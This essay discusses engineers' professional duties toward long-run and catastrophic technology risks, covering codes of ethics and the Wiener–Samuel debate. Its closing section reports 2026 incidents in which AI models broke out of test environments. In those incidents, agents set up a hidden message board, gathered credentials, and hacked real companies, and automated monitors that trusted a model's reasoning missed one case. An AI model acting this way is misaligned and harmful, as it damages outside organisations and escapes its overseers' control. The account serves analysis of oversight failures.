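# Whether engineers have a professional duty to address long-run and catastrophic technology risks

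## What professional obligations are and what is in dispute

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to the public, to employers and clients, and to one another because of their work. Most of it concerns harms close at hand, such as those caused by a beam too weak for its load or a safety test that nobody ran. A narrower dispute concerns harms that are very large, very far off, or both. Some engineers and computer scientists hold that their job is to build useful things well, and that distant dangers should be left to other people or dealt with later. Others hold that leaving such dangers alone is a choice for which their profession makes them answerable.

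Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the leading case, but the dispute is older. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1948 that automatic machines had a power for good and evil comparable to that of the atomic bomb, and in 1968 the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists, as Müller recounts in *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022). Life scientists joined the debate after 2000, when researchers published a way to make the mousepox virus more harmful, synthesized a polio genome and reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918. Their discussion of "dual use" research, which can serve good or bad ends, produced some careful writing on who has which obligations. That writing applies only partly to engineering, because the biologists worried mostly that a criminal would misuse a result, while an engineer may also fear that a system will do harm with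 no criminal involved.

An engineer might be one of many people building a large system. She expects it to do a lot of ordinary good, but she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe in twenty years. No law forbids the work, her employer wants it finished, and her part meets every specification. Does that risk give her an obligation to anyone, and if so, does she have it as an engineer?

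### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists tend to identify professions by status, income and education, which includes business managers and excludes plumbers. The philosopher Michael Davis prefers to define professions by their members' commitments. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, describes a profession as people in one occupation who organize voluntarily to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal, following standards "beyond what law, market, and morality would otherwise require". Thieves cannot form a profession because there is no morally permissible way to steal. Davis adds in *Profession and Professionalism* that technical managers, however well they are paid, have not formed one either, because they share no such ideal or common code.

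A professional obligation is a duty a person has because of their occupation, beyond the duties everyone has. Davis argues that it binds as a matter of fair play. People choose to present themselves as engineers, and those who do get work partly because employers expect them to keep to engineers' standards. Someone who takes the job and then does less than the standards require is taking advantage of a cooperative practice. That is a form of cheating, which is wrong unless something weightier excuses it. The engineer need not have signed anything. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998), Davis observes that the profession never accepts the defence "I didn't promise to follow the code", because a person makes that commitment by claiming to be an engineer.

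This argument has two limits. First, it supports only obligations to follow standards the profession actually has, and those standards change. Davis points out that engineers put the public's safety first (the paramountcy clause of their codes), that chemists have promised something weaker, and that engineers' own standards were once closer to the chemists'. If engineering standards don't cover a one-in-a-hundred danger twenty years off, fair play gives engineers no professional obligation about it, though ordinary morality still might. Second, the argument applies only to people who claim the title of engineer. Müller writes that computer scientists mostly do not see their field as a branch of engineering or as subject to its ethos. He suspects that one cause was an exemption from professional licensing that the American electrical and telephone industries won for their engineers.

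A different account rests the obligation on expertise and trust. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter from Cleveland State University, names three marks of a profession: advanced expertise, self-regulation and service to some public good. People crossing a bridge cannot check the structure for themselves, so they must trust those who can. On this account, a professional society's code records responsibilities that engineers already have, whether or not they are members. A code that doesn't mention distant catastrophes therefore settles little. The account also extends easily to people who write software, since the public cannot inspect a large program any better than a bridge. Its weakness is that it explains why experts must take care without specifying how far ahead they must look.

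Professional obligations overlap with legal ones but are distinct from them. Davis holds that professional status does not depend on a state licence, and that a clause in a code requiring obedience to an unjust law would be void, as a promise to do wrong is void. Courts also rely on professional practice to decide what the law requires. Under what American courts call the standard of care, an engineer is negligent if she falls short of what competent practitioners ordinarily do in the same circumstances, as described by expert witnesses from the field. Courts are therefore unlikely to find an engineer negligent for failing to assess dangers twenty years ahead if hardly any competent practitioners assess them.

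Meeting a professional obligation is also different from doing what an employer says. The textbook illustrates this with Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before the January 1986 launch, his engineers unanimously advised against it because cold could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from closing properly. Lund agreed, but NASA pressed for a launch, and his superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the next morning a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The usual verdict is that he gave up his independent judgment and put the company's interest above the astronauts' safety.

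Someone who thinks Lund was plainly wrong can still be unsure what the engineer with the one-in-a-hundred worry should do. Lund faced a danger that was hours away, with a known mechanism and data from earlier flights, and the launch could not go ahead without his approval. Her estimate is rough, the danger is two decades away, and she has no veto.

### Refraining, warning and averting

Discussions of "responsibility" for a technology conflate several duties that differ in how demanding they are. A duty to refrain is a duty not to create a danger, which for an engineer might mean declining a project or refusing to build a part that worries her. A duty to warn is a duty to tell others about the danger, which might mean sending a memo to her manager, or a report to a regulator if the manager does not act. A duty to avert is a duty to work on preventing the danger, which might mean spending months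 or years making the system safe.

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, proposes a more detailed list of duties for researchers whose results criminals might misuse: stop the research, look systematically for dangerous applications, inform the authorities, and keep dangerous results unpublished. Stopping and withholding are ways to refrain, and informing is a way to warn. Looking for dangerous applications belongs only partly to warning, because Ehni also wants it done to find counter-measures. Warning depends on this search, which takes time and skill.

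Each duty comes in weaker and stronger versions. A 2005 statement by the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, contains a very weak duty to refrain. The statement, endorsed by the academies of more than 60 countries, told scientists to refuse research "that has only harmful consequences for humankind", according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Hardly any real project meets that description, and the engineer's system does not, because it has ordinary uses. The same statement told scientists always to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, a duty that would apply to far more projects. Versions of the duty to warn usually differ in how soon the harm must be expected. The Cleveland State University chapter uses "duty to warn" only for imminent harm, as when an inspector finds a building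 about to fall and must break a client's confidence to say so. A harm twenty years away would not qualify. The chapter treats whistleblowing, in which an insider goes outside the normal chain of command to disclose a danger or wrong, as a separate and wider obligation that does not require the harm to be imminent.

Someone might accept a duty to refrain from causing harm but resist a duty to avert it. Philosophers have long drawn a similar line between negative duties, which forbid harming people, and positive duties, which require helping them. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, explains why negative duties seem stricter. Someone who harms you leaves you worse off than you would have been without them, while someone who merely fails to help does not. Avoiding harm also seems easy, since most people do not assault anyone on a typical day, whereas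 the duty to help has no obvious limit.

Lichtenberg accepts part of this. A passer-by should pull a drowning child from a pond, and a person who pushed the child in has an extra reason to do so, even if the push was an accident. But the example does not show how much weight that extra reason adds. Avoiding harm also stops being easy when the harm comes from many small contributions to a large process, as it does with carbon emissions. The engineer helped to build the cause of the catastrophe, so any reason she has to help avert it is stronger. But her contribution is one among a great many, and she could lose her job if she avoided making it.

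Professional obligations also differ from acts that are admirable but optional, which philosophers call supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to a 1958 essay by J. O. Urmson about saints and heroes, such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The act is good, but nobody may blame a soldier who doesn't do it. If the engineer gave up her career to work on preventing the catastrophe, many of her colleagues would admire her. The dispute is over whether colleagues who did not do the same would have done anything wrong.

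Ehni calls all four of his duties imperfect, Immanuel Kant's term for duties that leave room for judgment about when and how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an imperfect duty is as compelling as any other. An engineer with an imperfect duty to avert could choose when and how to act on it, but could not choose never to act.

### Catastrophic, existential and long-run risks

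A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second, broader part of that definition comes from philosophers. *Engineering Existential Risks* (Mitcham, 2021) reports that Nick Bostrom counts any outcome that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and that Toby Ord includes a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

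Lawmakers define these risks differently. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code limits existential risk to human extinction and defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which covers frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), sets a much lower threshold. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage. Human extinction would mean more than a hundred million times as many deaths as the California threshold, so two people who agree that engineers must prevent "catastrophes" may have very different events in mind.

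All these terms describe how large a harm would be. "Long-run" describes when it would arrive, which for a long-run risk is years, decades or generations after the work that causes it. A catastrophic harm can come soon. A large dam above a city can fail in its first season and drown thousands, and an engineered pandemic could be existential and arrive next year. The planners of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository in Nevada, by contrast, had to design for a future so remote that, in Davis's view as Mitcham reports it, the project looked more like science fiction than engineering, although a leak there would most likely harm only one region.

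The distinction matters because different objections apply to each kind of risk. Doubting that engineers can foresee anything twenty years ahead is no reason to ignore the dam. The risk in the engineer's own case is catastrophic, long-run and improbable. Its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size, may still be large. For example, a one in a hundred chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. But that figure is for the whole system, not her share of the work.

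### The two views and the ground between them

On the useful-tools view, engineers should concentrate on concrete, beneficial applications. People who hold this view still test what they build, fix what breaks and take known hazards seriously. But they think that engineers do most good where they can see the effects of their work, and that guesses about events decades away are too unreliable to guide it. They add that deciding which uses of a technology to allow is the job of legislators, regulators and specialists, and that an engineer who sets aside useful work because of a speculative danger deprives real people of its benefits. If the danger becomes real, they argue, engineers will by then know enough to act on it.

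On the long-run-duty view, engineers must take account of serious long-run risks from what they build. Most people who hold this view do not want to halt technology. They argue that the people who make a powerful technology understand it earlier and better than anyone else, and can often change it most easily before it spreads. Mitcham, adapting Ord, argues that engineers who give humanity unprecedented power take on unprecedented responsibility for its use. On this view, the victims of a distant catastrophe would be as real as the users of a current product, and an engineer who declines to think about them has still made a decision on their behalf.

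Other positions lie between these two or outside them. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what to pursue without morally appraising its likely uses. That goes further than the useful-tools view, which requires attention to uses that are near and visible. Ehni finds a theoretical basis for a similar stance in the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that science sorts claims into true and false and will eventually discover any truth, whatever anyone forbids. The philosopher Hans Jonas agreed that bans and secrecy would rarely work, but he still held scientists responsible to a very high degree, arguing that modern science is inseparable from technology and so can no longer claim to be mere contemplation. Their disagreement is therefore about whether being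 unable to stop a line of research excuses a scientist from responsibility for it.

*Taking due care* (2008) tests six proposed obligations of life scientists against criteria for preventable harm. It finds it reasonable to expect them to consider the bad uses of their research, protect access to dangerous material and report activities of concern, but it denies that they must prevent bioterrorism or respond to it. The duties it supports concern harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable". A harm with a one in a hundred chance of occurring is not highly probable, so an engineer who reasoned this way could conclude that she had no further duty once she had considered the danger and reported what she found.

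Others would shift responsibility from individuals to institutions because they distrust individual judgment. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that scientists are prone to bias when weighing the risks and benefits of their own work, and should share the task with bodies better able to assess it. Ehni likewise wants scientists and government to set up joint authorities that would take over most of the responsibility. This makes warning the engineer's central duty, since she may overestimate or underestimate a risk and someone else should check her estimate.

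The duties can also conflict. Suppose the engineer believes that she must help avert the catastrophe, and that only people inside the project know the system well enough to make it safe. Then the duty to avert gives her a reason to stay on a project that the duty to refrain gives her a reason to leave.

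## What codes of ethics say about future and catastrophic harm

Davis argues from fair play that engineers must follow the standards their profession actually has. The easiest of these to inspect are the codes of ethics that engineering societies publish. American engineers wrote their first codes to protect clients and one another. They added duties to the public later, and most American codes still contain little about people in the future.

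### How the public entered the codes

In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution that would have made it unprofessional for engineers to carry on with work after their employers overruled them on matters of "serious risk to property and life". The society's board rejected it and resolved instead that it was "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members" about such duties. Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, explains that the board regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour and took the proposal as something of an insult.

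In March 1912, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), a forerunner of today's IEEE, adopted a code that made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) describes the engineer's duties to the public under this code as little more than helping people to understand engineering and discouraging exaggerated claims about it. ASCE adopted its first code in 1914. Its six items, none of which mentioned the public, required members to be faithful agents of their clients and forbade them to slander other engineers, take their jobs, undercut their fees, review their work behind their backs or advertise boastfully. An engineer who worried about a one-in-a-hundred risk, but whose employer wanted the work finished, would have found a fairly clear instruction in the AIEE code to finish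 it.

Critics complained almost at once that the codes put too much emphasis on duties to employers and colleagues. Shortly before the Second World War, the major societies began drafting a common code, which the Engineers' Council for Professional Development completed. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) approved these canons in 1946, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, and by 1947 all eight major engineering organizations had adopted or assented to them. But some societies had kept their own codes alongside the canons to preserve particular provisions, and they came to rely on those codes instead, as Luegenbiehl and Davis recount. An engineer's written duties therefore still depend partly on which society she belongs to.

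ASCE did not adopt the paramountcy clause, under which engineers "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", until 1976. IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, adopted it in 2017. Before then, IEEE members agreed only to "accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. The *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* from NCEES, the national council of licensing examiners, covers thirteen codes as they stood in 2019. Eight use the words "hold paramount", and three more put the public first in different words.

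ASCE rewrote its *Code of Ethics* in October 2020. The code now requires engineers to "first and foremost, protect" the public, and it ranks their other duties in this order: to society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. ASCE (2020) explained that the old code gave little help to an engineer torn between, for example, telling the truth and keeping a client's confidences.

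The paramountcy clause puts the public's safety ahead of other considerations, but it does not specify how much danger is too much. Read literally, it would justify any reduction in danger, whatever the expense to the client, and engineers could never finish a project. In practice they use technical standards to decide what is safe enough, and the engineer in the opening example already meets hers. Supporters of the useful-tools view can also appeal to the word "welfare" in the clause. If the system does a lot of ordinary good, delaying it deprives the public of some of that good. The clause ranks the public above her employer but gives no rule for weighing a benefit to the public now against a danger to the public later.

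### The wording now in force

Codes have dropped or weakened some of their best-known references to the future. In the version of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' code that NCEES compared, members had to advise employers of harm to "present or future" public health and safety. SPE dropped those words when it revised its code in April 2025. The new rule covers actions that "may" harm the public, which is clearly a lower threshold of likelihood. The revision also introduces all the duties as applying to activities relating to SPE itself. That would exclude most of a petroleum engineer's work, although a rule about advising clients makes little sense with such a limit.

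The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) used to mention future generations in a guideline for interpreting its canon on sustainable development, but not in the canon itself. The canons in ASME's *Code of Ethics of Engineers* (2024) require members to consider sustainable development and do not mention future generations. NSPE decided in January 2006 that engineers "shall strive to adhere" to sustainable development in order to protect the environment for future generations, but eighteen months later it changed the wording to "are encouraged to adhere". ASCE's change is harder to classify as stronger or weaker. Its engineers once had to "strive to comply" with the principles of sustainable development and must now "adhere to" them. But the old code placed that duty in the same canon as the paramountcy clause, and the new one moves it to a separate category for the environment,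 which ranks below society (ASCE, 2021).

In February 2026 the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the United Kingdom, and the Royal Academy of Engineering added a fifth principle to their joint *Statement of Ethical Principles*. The Engineering Council (2026) gave fast-moving technological change as its reason. Under the statement, engineers have a duty to take account of long-term and intergenerational impacts. As far as is reasonably practicable, they must fully consider the risks of emerging technologies such as AI, anticipate misuse, and avoid shifting risks onto future generations (Engineering Council, 2026). The American codes still rank safety higher, since the British statement makes other people's health and safety only "a leading priority".

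The statement describes its contents as principles and "not rules", and the separate engineering institutions write the rules. The Institution of Civil Engineers' code, as modified in March 2026 (ICE, 2026), requires members to have full regard for the public interest, including "the wellbeing of future generations", and the institution reserves the right to discipline members who breach the code. IFE's *Code of Conduct* (2026), for fire engineers, lists things that members "shall" do, and one section of that list has the same title as the new fifth principle.

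The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) is the main code of ethics for people who write software, and AAAI, the society for AI researchers, adapted its own code from it. Principle 2.5 of the ACM code requires thorough evaluation of computer systems and their possible risks. Its guidance calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems and says that a system needs frequent reassessment, or should not be deployed, if its future risks cannot be reliably predicted. No other code in this comparison deals so directly with dangers still unknown when the work is done.

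The table compares the clauses most relevant to the engineer's case. It includes two more codes that require members to speak up about danger: the American Nuclear Society (ANS) code, as NCEES reproduces it, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers code (AIChE, 2015).

| Code | Reference to the future | How likely the harm must be | What the engineer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS, 2003 (in NCEES) | "present or future" health and safety | "might have adverse consequences" | Formally advise employer, client or authority; consider further disclosure if warranted |
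| AIChE, 2015 | "present or future health or safety" | "will adversely affect" | Formally advise employer or client; consider further disclosure if warranted |
| SPE, 2025 | None | "may adversely affect" | Advise employer or client; disclose further if necessary |
| IEEE, 2020 | None in this clause | "might endanger" | Disclose promptly; no recipient named |
| NSPE, 2019 | None in this clause | "endanger life or property", once someone has overruled the engineer | Notify employer or client and any appropriate authority |
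| ASCE, 2020 | "anticipated needs of society", in the preamble only | "any risks" related to the work | Tell clients and employers in good time |
| ACM, 2018 | "future risks" of a system | "might result in harm" | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act |
| Engineering Council, 2026 | "intergenerational" impacts | "potential harms" that are "serious or irreversible" | Apply precaution in proportion |
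| ICE, 2026 | "wellbeing of future generations" | No threshold | Have full regard for it; assess and manage relevant risks |

The ASCE phrase about anticipated needs appears in the code's preamble, which ASCE describes as a statement of aspirations, not an enforceable obligation.

### Whether the public includes people not yet born

The codes do not define "the public." This matters less for a catastrophe twenty years from now, because most of the people it would kill are already alive. The definition matters far more for a nuclear waste repository or for human extinction, where nearly all the people who stand to lose are not yet born.

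AIChE's phrase "present or future health" does not clearly cover people not yet born. It could refer only to harm that appears late, as when a worker breathes in a dangerous fibre at thirty and falls ill at sixty. The nuclear society's phrase, "the present or future public and fellow worker health and safety", is easier to read as including future people, because "future" can describe the public. That reading would suit the nuclear industry, whose waste will remain after the people who produced it have died.

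Most codes can fairly be read as including people not yet born in "the public". One argument against this reading is that drafters who had later generations in mind named them, which would have been unnecessary if "the public" already covered them. But ICE names the wellbeing of future generations as one part of the public interest, and NSPE's clause on future generations comes under a general duty to serve the public interest, so both bodies evidently see the public interest as including later people. Among the member codes in the table, however, only ICE's states as a rule that engineers must have regard for the wellbeing of future generations.

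Codes that mention future generations often address harms other than catastrophe. NSPE defines sustainable development as meeting human needs while conserving environmental quality and natural resources, which covers an exhausted aquifer better than a machine that gets out of control. The British principle is worded more broadly, but IStructE's *Technology stewardship and structural engineering* (2026) applies the updated statement to matters such as embodied carbon, biodiversity and resilience. Those are sensible concerns for people who design buildings, but they show that a profession can readily accept a duty to the future without thinking much about catastrophe.

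Under ASME's old guideline, when a trade-off between economic, ecological and social issues became a "clear threat" to public health or safety, the guidelines for the canon on holding public safety paramount applied. A threat with a roughly estimated one-in-a-hundred chance of causing harm would hardly count as "clear".

### Whether a one per cent chance is enough

Read literally, the IEEE duty to disclose factors that "might endanger" the public covers even a one per cent chance of harm, so it covers the engineer's worry. The nuclear society's clause and ACM's do too. But nearly everything engineers make might endanger someone, and disclosing every such factor would obscure the important ones. Readers therefore have to supply a threshold that the text lacks.

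An obvious way to decide whether engineers must disclose an unlikely harm is to rank dangers by expected harm, which takes account of size as well as probability. A one per cent chance of mass death would then need special disclosure, even though the same chance that a toy will pinch a finger would not. None of these codes ranks dangers this way explicitly, but two come close. The Engineering Council asks for proportionate precaution where harms are serious or irreversible, and ACM requires professionals to report any issue that might result in "major risk". On this reading, an engineer must report a possible catastrophe even if she thinks it is unlikely.

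A chemical engineer who sees a one per cent chance that her work will cause a catastrophe could argue that her code's duty does not cover this risk. The duty applies when she perceives that a consequence of her work "will" adversely affect health or safety, and she thinks that almost certainly nothing will happen. But safety is itself a matter of risk, so a system that exposes people to a one per cent chance of catastrophe has already made them less safe, even if the catastrophe never comes. This reply is persuasive for "safety" but weaker for "health", and a chemical engineer who rejected it would not obviously be misreading her code.

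An NSPE member faces a different obstacle, because her duty to notify arises only after someone overrules her professional judgment, and she has not yet given one. She would first have to raise the concern with her manager and, if the manager dismissed it, decide whether the circumstances "endanger life or property", which suggests a more definite danger than the one she sees. The duty is simpler for a civil engineer, because ASCE requires members to tell clients and employers about "any risks and limitations related to their work", with no minimum probability and no need for anyone to overrule them first. She could still argue that the danger comes from the whole system and not from her work, since her part is one of many.

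The engineer's firmest duty is to tell her employer. Codes usually name whom to tell, but the IEEE clause requires disclosure without specifying a recipient. A member could meet the literal requirement by sending her manager a memo, but that would not help the public if the manager suppressed it.

### Competence, objectivity and confidentiality

The competence clauses in these codes give an engineer less reason to stay silent about catastrophic risks than they seem to. They allow engineers to perform services only in their areas of competence, and few engineers are trained to forecast catastrophes. But the clauses govern the work that engineers undertake, and reporting a worry to a manager is not a service that anyone has hired them to perform. The clauses can also support disclosure. Under ACM's Principle 2.6, a professional who finds that she lacks expertise the work requires must disclose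 this, and the employer can then find someone who has it, allow time to acquire it, or drop the assignment. If building a system responsibly includes judging its long-run dangers, and nobody on the project can judge them, the employer needs to know about that gap.

The rules on objective statements constrain her more. ASCE members may express professional opinions only when based on "adequate knowledge and honest conviction". The IEEE text that NCEES compared requires members to be "honest and realistic" in estimates based on available data, and there is little data on unprecedented catastrophes. She could not present a one per cent chance of the system killing a million people as an engineering finding, but she could accurately report that she has a concern, describe the mechanism, give her rough figure and explain how little evidence supports it. The Engineering Council requires such candour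 from engineers, who must communicate "uncertainty, limits of evidence, and unknowns". ACM cautions that misguided reports of risk can themselves do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully before making one.

Confidentiality does not prevent her from telling her own employer about a danger in the employer's own system. The conflict begins if she wants to tell anyone else. The codes resolve it in quite different ways:

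- AIChE requires members to consider further disclosure "if warranted", and also to act for employers while "never breaching confidentiality". Chemical Processing's *Corporate Misdeeds*, a trade-press article, complained that the first clause only "hints at" whistleblowing. A member who wanted to obey both clauses could describe the danger in general terms and keep the employer's technical details to herself.
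- NSPE forbids members to reveal information without the employer's consent, except where the law or the code itself authorizes or requires it. The duty to notify an appropriate authority therefore creates its own exception, but only after someone has overruled the engineer.
- ACM lifts the duty when the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organization's regulations or the ACM code, and then only for disclosure to appropriate authorities. A dangerous project that breaks no rule gives her no such evidence. If her managers knew that nobody could predict the system's risks and deployed it without any plan to reassess them, she could argue that they had breached Principle 2.5.
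- ASCE places confidentiality among duties to clients and employers, fourth in its order of priority, so protecting the public overrides it.

ASCE's ranking is the clearest of the four, but it helps the engineer only if disclosure would protect the public. Few people would doubt that it would when the danger is certain and close. If the danger is twenty years away and has a one per cent chance of occurring, her employer could argue that she exposed its secrets based on a guess, and the ranking does not settle who is right about the danger.

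### What the codes require beyond warning

No code in the table requires an engineer to leave a lawful project because of a small chance of distant catastrophe. The closest American rule, from NSPE, requires an engineer to notify the proper authorities and withdraw if a client insists on plans that do not conform to applicable engineering standards. That rule does not apply to the engineer on the lawful project, because her part conforms to those standards. Leverich's rejected resolution was stronger in this respect than later codes, because it would have applied to any serious risk on which an employer overruled an engineer.

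The ACM code comes closer to a duty to refrain. Principle 2.5 warns against deploying unpredictable systems without reassessment, and the code's guidance on security suggests that not implementing a system may be the best option where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable". But the engineer does not decide whether to deploy a system, and regular reassessment would meet the condition in Principle 2.5. Principle 2.6 makes a professional's own ethical judgment the final guide to whether she works on an assignment. This supports an engineer who refuses but does not oblige her to refuse, and it also supports a colleague who judges the same project acceptable and stays.

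A duty to avert catastrophic harm is harder to find in the codes. The ACM code obliges those responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it, but this offers little protection against a catastrophe that nobody can undo. ICE members must assess and manage the relevant risks to their projects and pay particular attention to unknowns. That requirement supports safety work on their current projects, but it is hard to extend to every contribution an engineer's work might make to events decades later.

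The most promising text is ACM's Principle 3.7, on systems that become part of the infrastructure of society. Leaders must act as stewards of such systems and monitor how far society has come to depend on them. ACM counts anyone with influence in a group as a leader, so the principle covers people further down an organization than its wording first suggests. If nobody has yet set suitable standards of care, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone writes them. For an AI system that hospitals, banks and governments had come to rely on, this would mean helping to write safety standards before anyone else required them, which goes well beyond reporting a concern. But the principle applies only once a system has become part of society's infrastructure, and some catastrophes could happen before then.

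The words "catastrophe" and "extinction" do not appear in the rules of ACM, ASCE, AIChE, ASME, SPE or ICE, or in the British statement of principles. None of these texts requires an engineer to choose work on preventing such events over other useful work. An engineer who told her employer about the one per cent danger, explained honestly how uncertain it was, and then went back to her assigned part would break no explicit rule in any of them.

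## The case for concentrating on useful tools

Supporters of the useful-tools view think that an engineer who reports a distant danger and then goes back to her assigned work is doing the right thing as well as following the codes. They argue that machines do only what people tell them to do, that it is too early to work on dangers decades away, and that such work takes attention from existing harms and benefits. These arguments come mostly from computing, where the dispute goes back at least to 1960.

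### Whether machines do only what people tell them

Wiener, who had publicly refused in 1947 to help with guided-missile research, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may not be able to correct a machine in time. He accepted that they might eventually understand anything a machine did, but they might need far longer to understand it than the machine needed to do it, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall. He was attacking the popular assumption that nothing can come out of machines that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what machines do.

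His evidence came from checkers programs that recorded past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the number of pieces lost. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener thought such machines were already partly outside their makers' control. He added that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because someone also has to know that it needs stopping. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could collect enough experience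 of real nuclear war and survive. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a victory under the scoring rules but destroyed the country.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program of this kind, and he reported in his paper on it that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 or 10 hours. He nevertheless published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper of Wiener's,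 still called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

If Samuel was right, a machine is dangerous only when somebody specified or used it badly. Engineers already have duties about bad specifications and can find them well by testing. Bad uses are a matter for the law. A special duty about the distant future would then have no further danger from the machines themselves to address. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera, made a similar point in October 2026. He said that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). Ng wants the people who direct an AI system to answer for it, and he warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it".

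Wiener could have accepted most of this. In a 1949 draft for the New York Times, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, whereas Wiener worried about whether anyone could predict that behaviour and stop it in time. The bottle factory ruins its owner even though everything it does follows from his instruction.

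Samuel's account also fits current AI less well than it fit the programs of 1960. Developers of a large AI model run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. They do not write the rules by which the model turns an instruction into an action, and they often cannot explain why it acts as it does.

### The break-ins of 2026

Four AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered the systems of real outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left an internet connection open, while an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) escaped by finding and using an unknown security flaw. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems after a testing partner's mistake, according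 to Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026). These cases are a fair test of Samuel's claim because the models had assigned tasks and their developers did not intend them to attack anyone real.

Anthropic's first account was close to Samuel's view. Its Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Their instructions said, wrongly, that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded in July that "the models did what their evaluation asked", mostly under a false belief about where they were, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. On this reading, the harm resulted from a false statement that people had put in the instructions.

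In September Anthropic withdrew part of that account. The case that most worried Anthropic involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when researchers re-ran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic described the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

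A defender of Samuel could point out that Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and that it believes none would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Breaking into a real company to finish an exercise looks like the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel described. But he thought the programmer specified the rules by which such intentions arise, and Anthropic had specified no rule that a model should explain away evidence. Its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

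The OpenAI case is harder to fit to Samuel's description. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working separately on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these exercises set up a hidden message board, reached the internet, and looked for answers by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Some stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and credentials for the group. Many already had the right answer but carried on for days because they had misunderstood how the test would be graded. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

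The timing also supports Wiener's point about information. OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any day. One of its teams noticed messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were, and restarted the tests. The agents then spent more than a week inside other systems before OpenAI discovered what they were doing, following a security alert on July 19. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested new automated monitors on its own incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they followed the model's reasoning and also classified the environment as a simulation.

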